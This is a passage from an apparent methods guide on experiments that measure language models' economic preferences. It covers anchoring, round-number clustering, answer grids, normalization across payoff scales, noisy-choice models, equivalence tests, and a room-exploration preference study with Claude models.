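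If the condition without an anchor leaves out the whole anchoring question, a difference in answers could come from the number or from being asked an extra question. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, had models act as managers who allocate a budget, with 11 possible answers from 0% to 100%. One version of the prompt first asked whether the manager intended to allocate more than, for example, 87%, and the other left this question out. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, avoided this problem by keeping the sentence that contained the anchor and replacing the anchor's digits with Xs that took up the same number of tokens.

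### Irrelevant numbers

Owusu and colleagues used 100 factual questions with numerical answers. Before each question, a sentence about a slot machine gave a low or a high number as the anchor. The model picked from nine options, which included the correct answer and both anchors. The researchers averaged over 20 random orders of the options for each question.

In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, the low number lowered the average answer by 14% of the range of the options, and the high number raised it by 20%. The options roughly span the two anchors, so the index is about 0.34, close to the figure for people in the wheel experiment. The index for the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B was only about 0.09. These shifts are clear cases of anchoring because a slot machine's number gives no information about the question.

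*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) found a smaller effect in six open models with at most 7 billion parameters, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. Valencia-Clavijo computed the probability that each model assigned to every answer from 0% to 100%, then took the average weighted by those probabilities. Unlike collecting written answers, this can reveal a shift too small to change the most likely answer. The five questions were variations on the wheel experiment, such as the percentage of Asian countries in the United Nations, again with anchors of 10 and 65. The median shift across models was 7.17 percentage points, an index of 0.13. Most shifts were in the expected direction, including with five other pairs of anchors 55 apart, but Llama-2-7B sometimes shifted the opposite way.

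All of these models are small and old by current standards. The questions also have correct answers, unlike a question about how many points to give away. According to Owusu and colleagues, earlier work by two of them found that models resist anchors when confident, even if wrong, and remain susceptible when unsure. If the same is true of preferences, anchors will matter most when a model is nearly indifferent between several answers.

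### Earlier offers

In bargaining experiments, the anchor may be another player's offer. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had models buy and sell 161 items from online advertisements. In one condition, the researchers instructed the seller to open with a price above its target. In another, they also warned the buyer that the seller would do so. Each condition had 322 negotiations.

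The researchers scored the final price on a scale from 1, the buyer's target price, to 0, the highest price they counted as acceptable. The next table shows how far the score fell when the seller opened high. The first two buyers faced GPT-4o as the seller, and the other two faced Qwen2.5. The models o1 and QwQ reason at length before they answer.

| Buyer | Fall without a warning | Fall with a warning |
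|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ | 0.26 | 0.00 |

A fall of 0.38 means that the buyer gave up about 27% of the gap between the two sides' target prices. Reasoning helped QwQ, a model built on Qwen2.5, with or without a warning about what the seller was doing, but it helped o1 only with the warning. Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring, but o1's result without a warning doesn't support this.

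These figures may also include effects other than anchoring. In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller opened at $2,550 and settled for $2,150. When told to open high, it opened at $2,750 and settled for $2,450. The opening price rose by $200 and the final price by $300, which would give an index of 1.5. Anchoring alone should not move the final price by more than the change in the opening price. The instruction may have made the seller tougher throughout, or the difference may be chance, since these are single conversations. To isolate the effect of the opening price, an experimenter can replace the seller with a script that makes the same later offers every time.

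Asking the model whether the opening offer affected it is unlikely to help. GPT-4o buyers paid more when the seller opened high, yet they rated the negotiation process slightly better (5.42 against 5.30 on a seven-point scale). Takenami and colleagues suggest that buyers saw the seller's concession from a high opening price as a success.

### Anchoring inside the network

Owusu and colleagues also looked for the parts of a model that produce the anchoring effect. They ranked the connections that pass information between the model's components by how much each contributed when an anchor made its own option more competitive with the correct one. To test the ranking, they ran the prompt without the anchor, kept the activity in the top-ranked connections, and replaced the rest with activity from the prompt with the anchor. If the model still answered as it did without the anchor, the top-ranked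 connections accounted for the difference.

In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has no instruction tuning, the top 5% of connections preserved about 92% of the difference for low anchors. About two-thirds of the top-ranked connections for low anchors were also top-ranked for high ones, and each set preserved nearly as much of the difference for the other kind of anchor. Low and high anchors therefore seem to affect a model through mostly the same connections.

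The route was less stable between versions of a model. The top 5% of connections chosen from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen preserved only 29% of the difference when tested in the base version. The connections were in the middle and later layers of Qwen but in earlier layers of Llama. A remedy that works on one version of a model may therefore fail on another, so experimenters should repeat any test for anchoring after switching versions.

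### Remedies

*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) is the most systematic test of remedies, though its models are now several generations old. Lou and Sun gave OpenAI models 62 forecasting questions that an earlier study had put to people. The average index was about 0.45 for GPT-4 and 0.61 for people. The effect was strongest when the anchor was another person's prediction. For example, GPT-4 was asked for the temperature in Ottawa on a Sunday and told that it had been 68°F the Sunday before. It answered 68 when it saw no prediction. When it saw a prediction of 60 or 76, its average answers were about 61 and 76, an index of 0.93, even though it was reasoning step by step.

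Four remedies failed on the 12 questions with predictions: step-by-step reasoning, having the model state general principles first, having it reflect on its answer, and telling it to ignore the prediction. Even when GPT-4o was told to ignore the prediction, its two average answers to the Ottawa question were 15.6 degrees apart. Using another person's forecast can be sensible, unless the model has been told to ignore it.

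Showing both predictions worked better. On eight of the 12 questions, the predictions lay on either side of GPT-4's original answer, and its new answers stayed close to the original. On the other four, both predictions were higher than the original answer, and GPT-4's answers remained too high. The success may be partly accidental, because 68 is also the midpoint between 60 and 76, so GPT-4 could have reached it by averaging. An experimenter who shows one stingy and one generous example may only be anchoring the model to their midpoint.

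The experimenter can also remove the number entirely. Wang and colleagues did this in their budget tasks, where the example put 90 points into one account and 10 into the other. Consistency didn't change significantly in the risk task. In the sharing task, it rose slightly for GPT-4o and fell for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-7B. But a model can be just as consistent while giving away more or less, so we can't tell from these scores whether the example pulled choices towards 90 and 10.

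Every version of the dictator and ultimatum games included the $60 and $40 example. GPT-4o doesn't seem to have copied it. It gave away $50 in the dictator game, and as the responder in the ultimatum game it would accept $1, although the example showed a responder accepting $40. The example's effect on the other three models is harder to judge without a version that omits it.

Wang and colleagues recommend using examples in complex tasks to help a model understand the rules. Most simple tasks don't need an example. The sentence "You keep whatever you don't give away" explains the dictator game without suggesting an amount. If an example is necessary, the experimenter can vary its numbers between runs.

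### Where answers gather on round numbers

A round-number effect occurs when answers cluster on numbers such as 10, 50 or 100 more than the decision problem explains. *CBEval* (2024) had language models grade student essays, and the grades clustered on multiples of 5. The most common grade was 65 out of 100.

In a point-based experiment, rounding can hide a small change in preferences or exaggerate it. Suppose a model rounds its gifts to the nearest 10 points. If a new condition raises its unrounded gift from 41 to 44, it gives 40 both times, and the change is invisible. If the unrounded gift rises from 44 to 46, the model gives 50 instead of 40, and a 2-point effect looks like a 10-point one.

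Round numbers in the question can also affect the answer. *CBEval* varied a stock's percentage loss from 0 to 100 and recorded the probability that GPT-4o-mini would prefer that stock. The probability had sharp peaks at multiples of 10, when it should have fallen steadily as the loss grew. If current models still do this, they might choose a task more often at a price of 30 points than at 29.

Models don't favour round numbers in every task, though. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated how likely open models were to give each possible answer when asked for a random number. Among numbers up to 100, 42 was most often the most likely answer. Apart from the lowest and highest numbers in the range, base models gave multiples of 10 about as often as an even spread would predict. Instruction-tuned models gave them at most 12% as often as an even spread would predict. People asked for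 a random number also tend to choose one that seems spontaneous, and 42 seems more spontaneous than 40.

The attraction to round numbers therefore depends on the task, so an experimenter can't measure it by asking a model for random numbers and then use that measurement to correct the results of a dictator game. The experimenter's software, not a model, should draw any random endowments or prices, because a model's choices can be far from random. The instruction-tuned model Gemma 3 4B gave 17 with a probability of almost exactly 1 when it was asked for a number from 1 to 30 and its reply had to begin with "Answer:".

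### Half or fifty

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o gave away exactly $50 of its $100 in all 100 runs of the dictator game. This could reflect a preference for equal shares or a habit of answering 50, and the two are impossible to distinguish when the endowment is $100.

DeepSeek-V3 consistently opened 50 of the 100 boxes in a risk task. In the standard version, one box contains a bomb, and the player earns a fixed amount for each box opened but loses everything if the bomb is among them. Opening k boxes avoids the bomb with probability (100 − k)/100, so the expected payoff is proportional to k(100 − k), which is highest at k = 50. DeepSeek may have been choosing half the boxes, the number 50, or the option with the highest expected payoff.

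Endowments that are not round numbers can distinguish between such explanations in the dictator game. The next table shows how much a model would give away under six rules, two of which copy the example that gives $40 out of $100 in different ways.

| Rule | 100 | 70 | 97 | 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give half | 50 | 35 | 48 or 49 | 65 |
| Give half, rounded to the nearest 10 | 50 | 30 or 40 | 50 | 60 or 70 |
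| Give 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Keep 50 | 50 | 20 | 47 | 80 |
| Copy the amount in the example | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Copy the share in the example | 40 | 28 | 39 | 52 |

With an endowment of 100, the first four rules give the same answer. With 130, all six give different answers, so it is the most useful single endowment. An endowment of 97 helps detect finer rounding. A model that rounds to the nearest 5 would still give 65 out of 130, but it would give 50 out of 97 instead of 48 or 49. Using 70 as well as 130 shows whether the result holds on both sides of 100.

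The two rules for copying the example assume that the example still gives $40 out of $100. Normally the example should use the new endowment, so with 130 points it would keep 78 and give 52. But then a model would give 52 whether it copied the amount or the share. To tell these apart, an experimenter can leave the example unchanged in one condition.

In the risk task, changing the number of boxes to 130 distinguishes a tendency to answer "fifty" from choosing half the boxes or maximizing expected value. It doesn't distinguish the last two from each other, because 65 is both half the boxes and the choice with the highest expected value. Adding a second bomb does, because the average payoff is then highest at 43 boxes, while half is still 65.

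Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, used several endowments in a dictator game with Llama-3.1-8B. With $100, the model gave away an average of 46.4% with no persona, 49.1% when told it was generous and 22.1% when told it was selfish. The patterns were similar in variants of the prompt, some of which had endowments of $20, $70 or $128. A fixed gift of about $49 would have been 70% of $70, 38% of $128 and more than the whole $20, so the model seems to have chosen a share of the endowment more than a fixed amount. This is only indirect evidence about round numbers, because the variants were meant to check the wording of the personas and some changed other parts of the prompt.

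In an experiment with a shop, the prices have to scale with the budget. Multiplying a budget of 200 and prices of 20 and 50 by 1.3 gives 260, 26 and 65, which are less round but still whole numbers. A budget of 97 is less practical because the matching prices would not be whole numbers.

### Answer grids

Experimenters sometimes list the permitted answers to make replies easier to process. Wang and colleagues compared open answers with a list of 21 options, which were multiples of 5 for amounts between 0 and 100. The list significantly changed the results in 11 of the 20 combinations of four models and five decisions.

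Some answers had to change because the list left them out. With open answers in the ultimatum game, GPT-4o always gave $1 as the least it would accept, but the list skipped from $0 to $5. A model that would give $33 in an open answer has a similar problem. In the public goods game, where players contribute to a shared fund, the endowment was $20 and the list contained every whole dollar, so a change in that game would have to come from seeing the list.

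The list also made choices less consistent in small models. In the budget task about risk, the consistency score fell by 0.10 for Llama-3.1-8B and by about 0.08 for Qwen2.5-7B, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept their perfect scores. Wang and colleagues recommend open answers wherever possible.

Very short lists of options can also hide anchoring. Owusu and colleagues repeated their slot-machine test with two to nine options. Both anchors moved the instruction-tuned Qwen model in the expected direction on 66% of the questions with nine options, but on only 2% with two. With two options, high anchors lowered the answers on average. Finding no anchoring in a choice between two options therefore doesn't show that the same number would be harmless when the model names an amount.

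If the design needs a list of options, the experimenter can compare two lists, such as multiples of 5 and multiples of 7. A preference for giving about a third should lead to 35 with either list, while a preference for giving half would lead to 50 with the first and 49 with the second. If the answers differ between the lists by much more than rounding to the nearest option would explain, the list is also influencing how much the model gives.

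### Checks before and after a run

A small pilot can measure how much the amount in a worked example affects the model's gifts. For each run, software draws that amount at random from 0 to the full endowment. The experimenter then fits a straight line to the gifts against the example amounts. The slope is the average change in the gift for each extra point in the example, so it has the same meaning as the anchoring index. With an endowment of 100 and gifts that vary by about 10 points for other reasons, 200 runs estimate the slope with a standard error of about 0.024, so a slope of 0.1 would be easy to detect. Another 100 runs with no example show whether having one changes the average gift.

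The order of the price list should vary too. None of the anchoring experiments above used a price list, but the first price a model reads could affect how it judges the rest. Four items have 24 possible orders. Rotating the list puts each item first once in only four orders, although each item then keeps the same neighbours. Each item has to keep its price when it moves, or what the model can afford will change too. To check for a round-number effect, the experimenter can price one item at 28, 29, 30, 31 and 32 in different runs. Purchases should fall gradually as the price rises, so a peak at 30 would suggest such an effect.

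The experimenter should check how often each answer occurred before calculating an average. If half the gifts are 40 and half are 50, the average is 45, an amount the model never gave. A large excess of multiples of 5 and 10 means that small differences between conditions are unreliable. An excess of answers matching the number in the prompt's example suggests that the model copied it.

Repeated runs also add less information when a model's answers vary little. Wang and colleagues divided each model's standard deviation by the range of possible answers and averaged over the five decisions. The result was 0.030 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.054 for GPT-4o, 0.110 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.218 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.231 for people. When a model gives $50 in all 100 runs, the last 99 add almost nothing, and the standard error of zero doesn't measure how the model would respond to a slightly different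 prompt. It is more informative to spread the 100 runs over 20 prompts, with different endowments, examples and orders, and to calculate the uncertainty from the differences between prompts.

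## Comparing results across scales

A model that gives away 50 of 100 points and 65 of 130 gives away half both times. Normalization expresses results without the unit, here as a fraction, so that experimenters can compare runs or studies with different amounts. Every normalization relies on an assumption about what the points do, and a wrong assumption can create an apparent difference between scales or hide a real one.

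### Three normalizations

Experimenters can normalize spending, prices and the amounts at which a model changes its choice. The examples use the shop where a poem costs 20 points and a list costs 5. In the last row, the model chooses between a sure payment and a coin flip for its whole endowment or nothing. The experimenter raises the sure payment until the model takes it.

| Normalization | Formula | With 100 points | With 1,000 points |
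|---|---|---|---|
| Share spent | amount spent / endowment | 60/100 = 0.6 | 600/1,000 = 0.6 |
| Relative price | price / price of the cheapest option | 20/5 = 4 | 200/50 = 4 |
| Relative switching point | amount at which the model switches / endowment | 40/100 = 0.4 | 400/1,000 = 0.4 |

The share of the endowment spent is comparable across scales only if every other amount in the task grows in proportion to the endowment. Suppose a model always gives away half of what remains after a 10-point entry fee. If the fee stays at 10 points, the model gives away 45% of an endowment of 100 and 49.5% of an endowment of 1,000. Subtracting the fee from the endowment before dividing gives 50% in both cases.

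Whole-number limits cause a similar problem. A model that would give away 37% can give 37 of 100 points, but with 10 points the nearest option is 4, or 40%. In the shop, a model that buys as many poems as possible spends all of a 100-point endowment but only 60 points of a 70-point one (86%). Two studies with the same prices but different endowments could therefore report different shares spent for the same behaviour.

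Relative prices depend on which option is cheapest. If the experimenter adds a trivial task for 2 points, the relative price of a poem rises from 4 to 10, though its price in points hasn't changed. If an option is free, the formula divides by zero. Relative prices also leave out wealth, since a poem costs as much as four lists whether the model can afford five poems or fifty. Dividing the endowment by the cheapest price measures wealth in lists, and the model can afford 20 at both scales.

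When points are themselves the goal, the relative switching point is the measure most likely to mislead. Suppose that value = g + a × points, where a = 1 and g is 30 for a favourite topic and 0 for a dull one. The model will give up to 30 points for its favourite topic however many points it has. Dividing by the endowment gives 0.30 with 100 points and 0.03 with 1,000, as if the model's preference for the topic had become much weaker.

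Reporting the switching point both in points and as a share of the endowment avoids this mistake. If the number of points stays the same across scales, the model seems to value each point equally at every scale. If the share stays the same, the model seems to value each point less when the amounts are larger. The ratio between two switching points, such as 30 points for philosophy and 10 for gardening, can be calculated without the endowment because *a* cancels out.

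### Noisy choices

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and the size of the numbers may affect how often it does so. A common model of noisy choice gives the probability of picking the better of two options as

P = 1/(1 + exp(−βλΔ)).

Δ is the difference in value between the options at the original scale, λ is the scale factor, and β is the chooser's sensitivity, or how closely its choices follow value. When β = 0, the chooser is equally likely to pick either option. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) traces the formula to work by Duncan Luce in 1959 and Daniel McFadden in 1974, and notes that game theorists use it too.

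Suppose β = 0.5 and Δ = 2, and the options are to give away half the endowment or a tenth of it. The model assigns a higher value to giving half.

| λ | βλΔ | Runs that give half | Average share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 31% |
| 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 39% |
| 10 | 10 | almost 100% | 50% |

The model ranks the options in the same order at every scale, but the average normalized share it gives rises by 19 percentage points because it makes fewer mistakes.

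The way language models choose tokens gives some reason to expect them to behave like this. A model computes a score, or logit, for each possible next token and samples from the probabilities those scores imply. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) proves that this procedure is equivalent to adding random noise to the scores and picking the highest, with the sampling temperature setting the amount of noise. In *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026), language models inferred which of two boxes a coloured ball had come from, 20 times per scenario. Their choices fitted a curve of this kind and became more random as the temperature rose.

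Neither result shows that the gap between the scores grows tenfold when the printed amounts do. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* assumes that the same factor converts differences in value into differences in logits in every prompt. If that factor instead fell to a tenth when the amounts grew tenfold, rescaling would not change P.

*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) found little effect of scale in matching pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Making the prize ten times larger moved a model's average share of choices by at most 4.4 percentage points. According to the paper, scale has little systematic effect on people in similar games either. This is a weak test of the formula because when both players follow the equilibrium, each player's options are worth the same on average, so Δ is zero at either prize size.

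### Sharpening and reversal

If noise alone causes the change, the share choosing one option moves further from 50% as λ rises but stays on the same side, whereas a preference reversal moves the share across 50%. The next table compares these patterns with a third that can be mistaken for a reversal.

| Pattern | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening | 52.5% | 73.1% | almost 100% |
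| Reversal | 80.2% | 62.2% | 0.02% |
| Bias towards the option listed first | 40.1% | 62.2% | almost 100% |

The reversal comes from the earlier example, in which a favourite topic (g = 30) earns 10 points and a dull one (g = 0) earns 30. The points are multiplied by λ but g is not, so the favourite topic's advantage is 30 − 20λ. With β = 0.05, the model chooses the favourite topic in 80.2% of runs at the smallest scale, in 50% at λ = 1.5, and in almost none at the largest scale.

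In the last row, the better option is always listed second, and the model has a slight bias towards the first option. When the amounts are small, this bias outweighs the difference in value. When the better option is listed first instead, the model picks it in 64.6% of runs at λ = 0.1, which brings the average over both orders back above half, to 52.3%.

Chance can also produce an apparent reversal. If a model's true rate of choosing the better option is 52.5%, a set of 100 runs will favour the worse option more than a quarter of the time. It takes about 1,600 runs for 52.5% to be two standard errors above 50%.

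In one version of matching pennies, Google's Gemma 4 chose "Left" in 20.8% of its immediate answers when the base prize was $10, 39.8% when it was $100 and 24.8% when it was $1,000. The share moved towards 50% and back without crossing it, so the change was neither sharpening nor reversal. A fixed difference in value can't produce this pattern. The $100 result stood out at every temperature tested. *Do Language Models Mix?* concludes that the amount influenced choices as presentation does, not as an incentive.

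### Why one scale is not enough to estimate sensitivity

If a model picks the better option in 73.1% of runs, βλΔ must equal 1. At λ = 1, β = 0.5 with Δ = 2 and β = 0.1 with Δ = 10 fit this result equally well. Doubling the model's values has the same effect on its choices as doubling its sensitivity. The experimenter knows the λ in the prompt, but not how much the model's values grow with it.

Choices reveal the size of an effect only relative to the noise. *Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023) shows that an effect of size γ with noise of size σ produces the same data as an effect of size γ/σ with noise of size 1. *Nested logit* (2026) gives a version for models with several noise scales, in which multiplying every scale by a constant and dividing every coefficient by the same constant leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Economists usually deal with this by fixing the size of the noise,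 a convention that *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026) describes. The size of any single coefficient then depends on the convention, but the ratio of two coefficients, such as a topic's value in points, does not.

Adding scales gives more information. The log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), equal βλΔ, which is 0.1, 1 and 10 in the example. Log-odds that grow in proportion to λ are consistent with constant sensitivity and values that grow fully with the numbers, while constant log-odds mean the choices are invariant to scale. But the experimenter still measures only the product of sensitivity and the difference in value, so a model that becomes more careful with larger amounts can look the same as one that values them more.

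The value of β also depends on the unit used for Δ. Suppose a model picks the better option in 73.1% of runs when the endowment is 100 points and the options differ by 2, and also when the endowment is 1,000 points and they differ by 20. With Δ in points, β is 0.5 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, which looks like a tenfold loss of sensitivity. With Δ as a share of the endowment, Δ is 0.02 and β is 50 in both cases. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly measures utility in multiples of a set number of tokens, which keeps β comparable across games.

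### Amounts rated alone and together

The strength of a model's response to an amount can also depend on which other amounts it sees. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg had models rate gains and losses of £0.20 to £12 from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). They fitted curves in which the strength of a rating is proportional to the amount raised to the power ρ. Doubling the amount makes the rating twice as strong when ρ = 1, but only 15% stronger when ρ = 0.2. At ρ = 0.2, a tenfold increase in the amount makes the rating 58% stronger.

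When each amount appeared in its own prompt, the exponents for nine models ranged from 0.01 to 0.37, so the models often gave even small sums strong ratings. Two of the models also rated the amounts in a single list, and one at a time with their earlier ratings visible.

| Model | Alone | Earlier ratings in view | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, gains | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 nano, losses | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
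| Kimi K2.5, gains | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Kimi K2.5, losses | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.87 |

The same two models rated percentage changes in a stock's price, and the exponents again rose, from 0.26–0.43 alone to 0.98–0.99 together.

GPT-5 nano's line is nearly straight because, in 25 of its 30 runs with the full list, it used the amount itself as the rating, rounded to a whole number, so winning £12 became +12 and losing £12 became −12. It could do this only because every amount fitted on the rating scale. With amounts of £200 to £12,000, it would have needed another rule. Kimi's ratings rose more steeply than the amounts, so it wasn't just copying them.

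The limits of the scale may have flattened the curves for amounts rated alone, since a model that gives a small win +40 has little room left for a large one. Marks and Vollberg did not test a wider scale. Presenting the amounts in a list also changed the format of the answers, but exponents still rose in the runs that showed earlier ratings and kept the one-at-a-time format, so comparison probably explains at least part of the change.

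The models' choices matched the amounts of money more closely than their ratings given in isolation did. When choosing between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble, five of the nine models took the gamble in 94.3% to 99.9% of cases where it had the higher expected value and in 0.2% to 10.0% of cases where it had the lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B were less consistent, and GPT-4o mini took the gamble more than half the time when it had the lower expected value. When the expected values were equal, most models preferred the sure amount. The models' ratings did not reliably explain their choices better than the amounts of money did.

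A choice always involves at least two amounts, which may be why it resembles the joint ratings more than the isolated ones. Testing rescaling with one price per prompt may therefore give a different result from showing the whole price list. A pilot should show the model as many amounts per prompt as the main experiment will, and that number should stay the same at every scale. Showing several amounts doesn't guarantee invariance, however. The prompts in Han and colleagues' rescaled prisoner's dilemma showed all the payoffs together, and the models' choices still changed.

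Learning the value of options relative to one another can also cause mistakes. In the task used by *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), a chooser learns about options in fixed pairs and then faces new combinations. One option pays about 18 and is the better of its pair, while another pays about 21 and is the worse of its pair. In earlier experiments, people often chose options like the 18 over options like the 21. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024) explains that learning relative values helps within the original pairs but can mislead in new contexts. Multiplying every amount by the same factor doesn't change which option in each pair is better, so a chooser that learns relative values could pass a rescaling test and still misjudge amounts from different pairs.

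### Matched runs

Differences in wording, persona and order between prompts can hide an effect of scale. In a matched design, the experimenter runs each version of the prompt at every scale and compares the results within that version. Suppose the share spent has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points at each scale, and results from the same version at different scales have a correlation of 0.8. With 100 versions, the difference between two scales has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. With 100 unrelated runs at each scale, the standard error would be 2.8 percentage points, and reducing it to 1.3 would take five times as many runs.

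Han and colleagues had 200 matched sets per model. Each set contained ten games, one per scale, that used the same language and pair of personas. They also requested the same random seeds within each set, but the released data don't include the seeds. Sharing a seed does little to limit random differences between games, because changing the digits in a prompt changes the probabilities from which the model samples.

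The permutation test, in which the experimenter shuffles the scale labels, should preserve the matching. In a stricter version of their test, Han and colleagues shuffled the labels only within each matched set, 10,000 times. The effect of scale remained significant in all five main models, with a p-value of 0.0019 for Claude and 0.0001, the lowest that 10,000 shuffles allow, for the other four. Any shuffle also has to move whole games. Two players in one game react to each other, so shuffling them separately would make the results look more certain than they are.

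### A tolerance for "no change"

Failing to find a significant difference between scales does not establish invariance, because the study may have been too small to detect one. Even a trivial difference will be significant in a very large study, such as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which has more than 11,000 paired trials.

An equivalence test deals with both problems. The experimenter sets a tolerance, the smallest change that would matter, and then tests whether the data rule out a change that large in either direction. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes the usual procedure, two one-sided tests at the 5% level. These tests give the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the tolerance. The next table applies a tolerance of 5 percentage points to four made-up results.

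| Change between scales | Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 to 4.5 | no change that matters |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.2 to 2.8 | a real change, but too small to matter |
| 2 | 2.5 | −2.1 to 6.1 | inconclusive |
| 9 | 1.5 | 6.5 to 11.5 | a change that matters |

A change of 2 is "not significant" in an ordinary significance test whether its standard error is 1.5 or 2.5, although only one of these results supports invariance.

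The tolerance should depend on the finding it is meant to protect. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 percentage points because the groups of models it compared differed by 30 to 48 points, and it repeated the test with tolerances of 3 and 7. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) allowed 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, about a fifth of a standard deviation. If a model chooses philosophy 20 percentage points more often than gardening, a shift of 5 points would leave most of that difference, while a shift of 15 would remove most of it.

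Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, observes that most psychological theories don't specify which effects are too small to count, so researchers often set that threshold by the sample size they can collect. Narrower tolerances require more runs. If a model picks each of two options about half the time and scale has no effect, an experiment needs about 1,700 unmatched runs at each scale to have an 80% chance of showing that the choice rates differ by less than 5 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.8 between matched runs, about 340 pairs are enough.

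Researchers disagree about whether to fix the tolerance before the runs. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* reports the tightest tolerance that its data support, so the researchers do not choose it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) also calculates its bounds from the data, but warns that they only rule out larger effects and do not establish equivalence. This warning is persuasive for a claim of invariance, because every dataset supports some tolerance, even if it is too wide to be useful. The experimenter should set a tolerance before the runs and can also report the tightest one that the data support, which is about 4.5 points in the first row of the table.

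### Separate results for each model

Averaging across models can hide the effect of scale. If one model's cooperation rises from 40% to 60% with larger numbers and another's falls from 60% to 40%, their average is 50% at both scales. Something close to this happened in the rescaled prisoner's dilemma. Across the ten scales, the five models' average cooperation rate had a range of 0.154, while their individual ranges averaged 0.249 and Grok's was 0.636. In six of the ten pairs of models, the two cooperation rates tended to move in opposite directions as the scale changed.

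More data would not have fixed this, because a more precise average would still not describe any of the models. A single model can also dominate the average. When Han and colleagues removed Grok from their analysis of variance, the effect of scale shared by the other models explained only 0.9% of the variation and was no longer significant, even though each of those models had changed its behaviour.

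Averages within one model can also mislead. In about 60% of Qwen3's and Grok's ten-round records, the player either always cooperated or never did, compared with 8.6% of Claude's. A cooperation rate of 50% could therefore mean that a model mixes its moves in every game, or that it cooperates throughout half its games and defects throughout the rest. Plotting the results of individual games at each scale distinguishes the two cases.

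### When the choices themselves have changed

Dividing by the endowment reverses the experimenter's scaling of the numbers, but not its effect on the model's choices. In the earlier example, the model first bought three poems and eight lists, spending 60% of its endowment on poems. When its budget and all prices grew tenfold, it bought five poems and no lists, spending 100% on poems. The normalized figures make the change easy to see, but they don't show which purchase better represents the model's preferences. Their average, 80%, corresponds to four poems and four lists, which the model never bought.

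Subtracting 40 percentage points from every result at the larger scale would make the figures agree. But the experimenter can calculate that correction only after running both scales, and by then already has the original result. Applying the correction to another model would be a guess, since models can respond to scale in opposite directions.

A model of noisy choice can sometimes reconcile different results. If a language model picks the better option in 52.5% of runs at λ = 0.1 and 73.1% at λ = 1, dividing the log-odds by λ gives 1 in both cases, which is consistent with a single preference and constant sensitivity. The experimenter can test this explanation at λ = 2, where it predicts a share of 88.1%. If the share is 60% instead, the explanation is wrong.

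The method fails when a model makes the same choice every time, because the log-odds are then infinite. Marks and Vollberg had a similar problem in their stock-trading task, where some models' choices were almost perfectly predictable. Those models never took a gamble whose possible gain equalled its possible loss, which any degree of loss aversion would explain. The researchers therefore declined to interpret the loss-aversion estimates for these models. To measure the strength of a preference, an experiment needs some options close enough in value that the model doesn't always choose the same one.

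## Rerunning a preference experiment with new labels and numbers

Two published designs are good candidates for a rerun. In one, language models pay coins to enter rooms or earn coins by entering them. In the other, they can give up a point to avoid a stated pain. Researchers used both to estimate a model's preferences from the amounts it would pay or give up, but they didn't change the unit's name or multiply the amounts in either one.

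### Four rooms and 200 coins

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, let three Claude models explore a text environment with four rooms. Each room held 20 letters, and the model answered every one it opened. The letters in the favourite room covered subjects the model had named when asked what it would like to discuss, such as consciousness. The other rooms contained coding problems, repetitive tasks and harsh criticism of the model. Each model had ten sessions in each of three conditions. Sessions lasted 20 minutes, or 10 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

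Entering a room was free in one condition. In the other two, the model was told after its fourth letter that entering would now either cost it coins or earn it coins.

| | Favourite | Coding | Repetitive | Criticism | Starting coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to enter | 20 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 200 |
| Payment for entering | 2 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

The next table gives the share of letters that came from the favourite room. The brackets show the average number of letters read in the favourite room and in the criticism room. These averages match the published ones except for Opus 4's 4.4, which comes from the session-by-session counts (the published average is 4.0).

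| Model | Free entry | Entry costs coins | Entry pays coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% (4.6, 2.0) | 36% (6.0, 4.4) | 33% (3.6, 3.3) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% (9.8, 2.3) | 28% (3.8, 3.6) | 25% (2.5, 4.6) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% (2.7, 2.4) | 27% (3.3, 2.8) | 19% (2.3, 5.8) |

Opus 4 read the most letters in its favourite room in all three conditions. Sonnet 4 had the strongest preference when entry was free, but the preference almost disappeared when entry cost coins. Sonnet 4 also read more criticism when criticism paid best. Sonnet 3.7 had no clear favourite until coins were on offer.

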